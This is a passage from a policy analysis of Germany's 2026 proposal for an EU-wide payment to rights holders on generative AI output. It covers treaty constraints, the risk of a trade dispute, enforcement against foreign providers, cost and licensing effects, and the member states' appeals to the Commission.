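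Another treaty rule forbids countries from making the exercise of copyright depend on formalities, such as registration. France once let a collecting society license digital editions of out-of-print books unless the author objected within six months. In 2016, the Court of Justice held that this violated EU law because France did not ensure that each author knew about the plan. The EU later created its own rules for such books. An EU law on AI training would therefore be less open to legal challenge than a German one, but it should still include a serious effort to inform authors and a simple way to object.

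### Foreign rights holders and the risk of a trade dispute

The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, requires each country to give foreign authors the same rights as its own authors, including any it grants later. Calling the output payment a copyright claim helps the EU adopt it by majority vote, but American authors would then probably share in it. European customers might end up paying more for AI partly to support American publishers, while German authors received nothing comparable from the United States.

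Berne lets countries limit the resale right to artists whose own country also grants it, so American painters generally receive nothing from resales in the EU. It has no such exception for AI output. The EU could try to avoid the duty to pay foreign rights holders by putting the money into a fund outside copyright, but this would weaken the legal basis for adopting the payment.

Lawmakers would have more freedom with performers and record producers, because the treaties give foreigners in these groups fewer rights than foreign authors. In 2020, the Court of Justice held that member states may not exclude non-European performers from the radio fee, but that the EU legislature can restrict their right to it. The EU could therefore treat an American singer differently from an American songwriter, though it would have to explain why.

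A trade dispute with the United States is a greater risk than a copyright complaint. Many of the largest providers are American, and the US government has objected to charges on digital revenue before. In 2019, France introduced a 3 percent tax on certain digital services, but only for companies with at least €750 million in relevant revenue worldwide and €25 million in France. The US government concluded that the tax discriminated against American companies. In 2020, it announced 25 percent tariffs on French goods worth about $1.3 billion, then suspended them.

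The EU could answer that its payment would apply at the same rate to Mistral and OpenAI, and that American songwriters would be among the recipients. These are good arguments before a neutral panel, but US trade law allows the government to impose tariffs based on its own findings, without waiting for a panel. Winning at the WTO also has limits. After losing the dispute over music in bars, the United States did not change its law and instead paid $3.3 million into a fund for European rights holders to cover three years.

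Equal treatment is therefore worthwhile, even though it cannot rule out retaliation. The rules should not set a revenue threshold so high that American companies pay while nearly every European competitor is exempt.

### Providers without a European office

On 27 November 2026, a justice ministry spokesman left open how Germany would make Chinese providers pay, Unternehmen-Heute reported. The same difficulty applies to any company with no office or assets in the EU. A collecting society could win a judgment against such a company in Munich but would collect little without finding money to seize. Germany and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's civil judgments. Providers that ignore the law could then charge less than those that obey it and pay.

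Existing laws offer several ways to reduce this advantage:

- **A representative in the EU.** The AI Act already requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint one, with an exemption for many open-source models. Lawmakers could make the representative responsible for reporting revenue and receiving bills.
- **Liability for intermediaries.** Under the German charge on copying devices, importers and dealers can be liable as well as manufacturers. An AI law could similarly cover app stores and cloud companies that sell a foreign provider's service.
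- **Registration for foreign sellers.** Companies outside the EU that sell digital services to European consumers can already register in one member state and pay value added tax for all of them. The output payment could use the same sales records.
- **Loss of market access.** Authorities could stop a provider from selling in the EU if it repeatedly fails to pay.

These measures work best against companies that earn money from European customers. The provider of a free chatbot with no European revenue would owe nothing under a fee set as a percentage of revenue, even if the chatbot wrote millions of stories. It would owe something under a minimum fee based on the amount of output, which GEMA includes in its licence. But collecting that fee from a company with no assets to seize would still be difficult, and blocking its website over an unpaid copyright bill would be drastic.

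Freely downloadable models, such as those from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, are harder to cover because other companies can run them on their own computers. Under Open Future's proposal, supplying access to a model triggers the payment. If a cloud company in Frankfurt sold access to a DeepSeek model, that company would have to pay, and nobody would need to find the developer. The proposal would still not cover a business that runs the model on its own computers.

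At a low rate, few customers would probably start running models on their own computers to avoid the payment. If the payment adds €1 a month to a €20 subscription, the saving is unlikely to cover the cost of suitable hardware. A business that spends €100,000 a month on AI has a better reason to switch. The law can be drafted to make most commercial services pay, but it cannot cover every use of a model that is already on people's computers.

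### Who would bear the cost

The law would make providers pay, but KIberblick expects them to pass the cost on in their prices. How much they can pass on depends on competition. A provider whose customers could easily switch to a free service may have to absorb most of the cost, while one whose service companies have built into their daily work can raise its price more easily.

The table assumes a subscription price of €20 a month before tax and a payment set as a percentage of the new price. It does not account for customers who cancel.

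| Payment rate | Price if the provider passes on the full cost | Price if it raises the price by half as much | What it then keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | €20.20 | €20.10 | €19.90 |
| 5% | €21.05 | €20.53 | €19.50 |
| 30% | €28.57 | €24.29 | €17.00 |

If only 40 percent of the provider's revenue counted as coming from competing output, a 5 percent rate would raise the full-cost price to €20.41. A modest payment is therefore unlikely to make AI unaffordable, but it would also do little to make human work more competitive. A payment meant only to raise money for authors can stay small, while one meant to protect demand for human work has to raise the price enough for customers to notice.

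Small developers have a stronger objection, because some costs do not depend on a company's size. If the payment were 2 percent of total revenue, and counting and reporting competing output cost every provider €50,000 a year, a start-up with €1 million in revenue would spend €70,000, or 7 percent of its revenue. A provider with €500 million in revenue would spend €10.05 million, or 2.01 percent.

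Start-ups also face costs under the current rules. A study for the European Parliament warned that relying on voluntary licences alone risks high costs for clearing rights and too little training data, as PYMNTS reported. A start-up has to buy such licences before it has a product, and Senftleben cautioned that payments due that early can impede innovation, according to Wolters Kluwer. Output-based payments fall due when the company has customers, though a percentage of revenue still hurts a company that sells at a loss.

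CEPA, a think tank focused on US-European relations, wants independent authorities to monitor payments to creators, because unmonitored payments could become a significant hurdle for AI start-ups. Lawmakers could also let small providers use a standard estimate of competing output instead of measuring it.

An allowance would be better than exempting small companies. If every provider paid nothing on its first €2 million of EU revenue, the start-up would owe nothing and the large provider would save €40,000. American and European companies would receive the same allowance, which is easier to defend in a trade dispute than a French-style threshold. An allowance would also avoid a sudden bill for a company whose revenue grows from €1.9 million to €2.1 million, because the company would pay only on the last €100,000.

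### Providers that already hold licences

Under the German proposal, only rights holders who allow free training get a share of the pool, so they can't collect twice for the same permission. A provider might still pay twice. Suppose a company trains a song generator only on catalogues it has licensed for €20 million a year. Its songs still compete with human music, so on the reported terms it might also owe the output payment, all of which would go to rights holders whose songs the company never used.

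Whether this is unfair depends on which of the proposal's two justifications applies. The company should pay if the money compensates for competition, but not if it is charged in return for free training. Lawmakers have to settle which justification applies before they can decide on a deduction.

Among supporters of payment for output, Initiative Urheberrecht and Staats want it in addition to training licences, while de la Durantaye wants it only where no paid licence exists.

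A licence can also expressly cover output, as GEMA's can under the agreements that LG München I quotes. A provider that buys a licence for both training and output has a strong argument against paying again for the same music.

Lawmakers could deal with existing licences in several ways. If the generator in the example earns €100 million a year and the rate is 5 percent, it owes €5 million before any deduction.

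| Rule for licence fees | Payment to the pool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No deduction | €5 million | A fully licensed provider pays for free training it did not use |
| Deduct all licence fees | Nothing | A provider that licenses one expensive catalogue and uses the rest for free could also owe nothing |
| Reduce the payment by the licensed share of training works | Nothing if all works are licensed, €2 million if 60 percent are | Someone has to check the training records and decide how to weigh a hit song against an obscure one |

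The third rule best fits the German condition about free training. A provider that wants the reduction could be required to prove its licensed share, which would give it a reason to keep good records. But the reduction would shrink the pool as more valuable catalogues leave it.

Double payment can also arise between companies. A model developer may sell access to a start-up for €100, and the start-up may use it to sell songs for €300. If both pay 5 percent of their revenue, the pool receives €5 from the developer and €15 from the start-up, or 6.7 percent of what the final customers paid. Value added tax avoids this by letting businesses deduct the tax their suppliers charged them. Under the same rule, the start-up would deduct the developer's €5 and pay €10, and the pool would receive €15 in total.

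## Responses to the proposal and its path to EU law

Germany needs the support of the Commission, the European Parliament and enough other governments to turn its proposal into EU law. In November and early December 2026, it led joint appeals to the Commission for new copyright rules on AI. Press reports put the number of countries behind them at between eleven and fifteen.

### The member states' appeals

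The November appeals followed one from Spain. Eight countries, including Germany, supported a note that Spain brought to the EU culture ministers' meeting on 12 May, according to GESAC (2026), the umbrella organisation of European authors' societies. In the note, which the Council of the EU published, they asked for a thorough assessment of the existing rules. Agence Europe's *Eight EU countries in favour of fair remuneration for AI* described their aim as fair payment for AI's use of protected works.

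Euronews' *‘Time for action’* (2026) reported on 17 November that Germany and ten other countries were urging the Commission to propose new legislation. Two days later, in *IA et droit d’auteur*, Burnod (2026) expected twelve countries to make this request at the culture ministers' meeting on 20 November. Fifteen countries made it at the meeting, according to Schlinger's *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung* (2026).

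These three counts very probably describe one initiative that gained supporters within days, since the request and the meeting were the same. France seems to have joined late. Burnod reported that on 19 November French rights holders were still pressing President Emmanuel Macron and his government to support the initiative. A day later, France was among the fifteen.

Schlinger names Germany, Austria, France, the Netherlands and Spain as supporters, and Hesse (2026), in *KI und Urheberrecht*, adds Poland. The fifteen supporters wanted a bill as soon as possible and fair payment for authors and other rights holders when AI companies use their works. Germany's culture minister, Wolfram Weimer, who led the initiative, also called for more transparency about training data and better enforcement. He wanted AI companies to keep lawful access to protected works.

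On 3 December, thirteen countries led by Germany asked the Commission to change the copyright rules, according to 24 ore's *Trembëdhjetë vende të BE-së kërkojnë që kompanitë e inteligjencës artificiale të paguajnë* (2026). Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) describes the aim as requiring AI companies to pay creators. Teraz.sk's *Trinásť krajín EÚ navrhuje, aby firmy vyvíjajúce AI platili umelcov* (2026) reports that the thirteen asked the Commission to consider a statutory right to payment for creators whose works are used to develop AI.

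This was probably a separate text. It came two weeks after the ministers' meeting and named a particular legal instrument, and if the November text had still been collecting signatures, the number would not have fallen from fifteen to thirteen. At least two of the November supporters cannot have signed the later text, and its thirteen signatories may include countries that had not signed in November.

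| Date in 2026 | Countries | Supporters named in the reports | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | 8 | Spain, Germany | A thorough assessment of the copyright rules |
| 17 to 20 November | 11, then 12 expected, finally 15 | Germany, Austria, France, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain | A bill as soon as possible, with fair payment for the use of works |
| 3 December | 13 | Germany | Consideration of a statutory right to payment for works used in developing AI |

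As reported, none of the appeals endorses payment for output. In all of them, the reason for paying is that AI companies use people's works. Weimer said on 20 November, "Creative diversity must not be a free raw material for the AI industry." A week later, dpa reported that his own government wanted rights holders to allow free training on their works in return for a share of the output payment. The two positions are compatible only if that share counts as payment for using the works.

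The December request is closer to the German proposal than the November request is, because a statutory right would give creators a claim even if they never signed a licence. But the claim would arise from AI development, as in Geiger's model, so a government could support it while opposing a charge on output.

### How far the signatures would go in a vote

Even fifteen yes votes might not be enough for a qualified majority in the Council, because those countries must also represent 65 percent of the EU's population. The six that press reports name have about 59 percent, so the other nine would have to add roughly 28 million people. The EU's nine smallest countries together have only about 20 million.

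Germany, France, Spain and Poland could block a bill on their own, since four countries with more than 35 percent of the EU's population are enough. But if they rejected a bill because it offered creators too little, the 2019 rules would stay in force, and those provide no payment for commercial mining.

The signatures also may not predict how governments will vote later. Culture ministers backed the November appeal, but copyright bills usually go to internal market and industry ministers, who may give more weight to the cost for AI companies. Governments can change too, as France elects a new president in April 2027 and Poland is due to elect a new parliament that autumn.

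### Collecting societies, authors and the music industry

The stakeholder positions described here all predate dpa's report of 27 November. They concern AI and copyright in general, or the ministers' appeal, and do not commit any stakeholder to a view of the German model.

GEMA and GESAC both welcomed the appeal of 20 November. On LinkedIn, GEMA's chief executive, Tobias Holzmüller, called it a significant step and thanked Weimer for leading it, Schlinger reports. GESAC saw growing recognition that creators need legislation to secure their rights and pay. In these comments, neither group said whether payment should depend on training or output.

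In February, GEMA had asked for a model that covers both. KIberblick notes that Justice Minister Hubig's wording is close to what GEMA and Robert Staats of VG Wort had proposed, but found no proof that the government took the idea from them.

In May, GESAC objected to training "without authorisation, transparency and remuneration". The German model would address remuneration, and would partly address transparency by making opt-outs easier to check. It would still treat rights holders who don't opt out as having given permission, so a collecting society that insists on authorisation could support the payments but oppose this rule.

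Authors' groups have a similar reason to hesitate. A consultation submission on urheber.info, the website of Initiative Urheberrecht, argues that current EU rules give authors and performers neither meaningful control over the use of their works nor fair pay. It describes different harms to illustrators, photographers, translators, journalists, and film and music workers, and says contracts alone cannot prevent them.

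That last argument supports having collecting societies enforce the claim to payment, because an author with a weak contract could still be paid. The demand for control conflicts with the German model, because Initiative Urheberrecht wants an opt-in rule and the model keeps the opt-out.

The effect on record companies depends on whether they can sell licences. Warner Music and Universal Music already sell them, so small labels would be more likely to need the pool. But VUT, the association of independent music companies, has objected to pooled payments for streaming and might object to this pool too.

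### AI companies, industry associations and civil society

In July 2026, Bitkom's *Policy Paper Update on AI and Copyright* (2026) argued that uncertainty about regulation, particularly copyright, was driving AI investment away from Europe. It gave these figures:

| | United States | EU or Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI models produced in 2024 | 40 | 3 |
| Share of global AI funding | 61% | 6% |
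| Share of global capacity in clusters of AI chips, mid-2025 | About 75% | 5% |

The figures show a large gap but not its cause. Energy prices, the supply of venture capital and the size of American technology companies could explain much of it. In 2024, EU law already let companies mine works for free unless the rights holder had opted out, so a duty to pay cannot have caused the gap.

Bitkom argues more persuasively that companies plan AI infrastructure five to ten years ahead and that every quarter of regulatory delay widens the gap. A company planning a data centre in 2027 would want to know whether it will owe a share of its revenue in 2032. This is a reason to decide quickly, and a clear payment rule could be easier to plan for than years of lawsuits. But Germany's proposed duty to prove compliance with EU copyright law would create new uncertainty until lawmakers settle what counts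 as proof.

The coalition agreement promises that authors must receive fair payment for works "necessarily used" in developing generative AI. Bitkom also wanted this promise read in light of events at European level. The promise refers to development, so payment for output goes beyond its wording, although the government may see such payment as another way to keep the promise.

The American think tank ITIF had told the Commission in June that the law must keep training and output separate, whereas the German model deliberately connects them. ITIF treated AI imitations of performers as a narrower problem needing its own solution, which suggests it would prefer rules against specific harms to a general charge.

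Mistral's earlier position is the closest of any AI provider's to the German model, because the company had called for a levy on its own industry. But it wanted protection from lawsuits in return, which the German model would not provide for works whose owners opt out.

Two civil society groups, Open Future and Creative Commons, had also published models before dpa reported the German terms. Open Future's is closer to the German model, while Creative Commons rejects an individual right to payment.

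### What the Commission has said about payment

Satellifacts wrote on 3 December that "Brussels" had already called for AI companies to pay creators. That description fits the European Parliament's resolution of March 2026 better than the Commission's statements, which have been more cautious.

The Commission said in its outline of 13 May that it would consider stronger enforcement and try to make licensing between rights holders and AI providers easier, according to Europalov's *Opphavsrettsmiljø for europeisk kreativitet og innovasjon* (2026), an entry in a Norwegian database of EU law. The Commission's stated aim was to make Europe's creative sectors more competitive and support innovation.

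In its reply to Parliament's resolution, the European Commission again linked payment to licences. But it also promised to examine whether the text-and-data-mining exceptions still suit current conditions, and to consider changing the law. The reply therefore allows for a statutory payment but does not commit the Commission to one.

The Commission came closest to Germany's reasoning when it discussed the news media. It said it would assess whether current law can limit the "adverse substitutive effects" of techniques such as retrieval-augmented generation, which AI search summaries use, and examine how far the press publishers' right has helped publishers to license their content and get paid. It treated the replacement of human work as a possible reason to change the law, as Germany does for AI output in general. But it was discussing systems that use specific articles, and did not extend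 the argument to an AI-generated song that copies no existing work.

The Commission also announced a study of how to prevent, detect and remove AI-generated content that infringes copyright. Such a study would not measure how much lawful output competes with human works or how much income their authors lose to it, and both figures would be needed to set a rate for the payment Germany proposed.

### From the consultation to a law

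The Commission has closed its consultation but had not presented a draft by 28 November. OPI, the Greek copyright organisation, reported that the Commission expected a "possible" proposal in 2027, and KIberblick reports that the Commission's work programme lists it for the second quarter. The later dates in the table are based on the assumption that the bill will move as fast as the 2019 copyright directive did.

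| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2027 | The Commission presents an AI strategy for the cultural and creative sectors |
| Second quarter of 2027 | The Commission presents a legislative package touching on copyright |
| June 2029 | Voters elect a new European Parliament |
| Around the end of 2029 | Parliament and Council adopt the directive |
| Around the beginning of 2032 | Member states apply it in national law |

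The AI strategy is separate from the copyright bill and can set out the Commission's plans, but it cannot give a songwriter a claim against an AI provider. Members of the European Parliament adopted a recommendation on the strategy on 1 December, with 21 votes and three abstentions (Schlinger, 2026, *Europaparlament will KI-Strategie der EU auf menschliche Kreativität ausrichten*). The small number of votes suggests that a committee adopted it rather than the full Parliament. The Portuguese Christian Democrat Hélder Sousa Silva wants the strategy to put human creativity first.

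The EU's Court of Justice could also influence the bill. The European Commission told Parliament that the court would interpret the exception for commercial text and data mining in the Like Company case. Advocate General Szpunar gave his opinion in November 2026, and judgments usually follow within several months, so the ruling may arrive while the Commission is finishing its draft. If the court decided that the exception does not cover training generative models, developers would need licences, and rights holders would have less reason to accept a share of a pool.

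The content of the Commission's draft matters because, during most of the procedure, the Council needs unanimity to change a Commission proposal against the Commission's will. If the draft contained no payment for output and the Commission opposed adding one, the Council could approve the addition by qualified majority only in the final conciliation stage, which few bills reach. In practice, the Commission often adjusts its proposal to fit a compromise between Parliament and Council, but Germany would find it much easier to defend a payment that was in the draft from the start.

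The European election could cause further delay, because the current Parliament will have only about two years left when the package appears. If the current Parliament votes on its position before the election, that position stands and the new Parliament can continue from it. Otherwise the work lapses unless the new Parliament decides to resume it, possibly with a different majority and lead negotiator.
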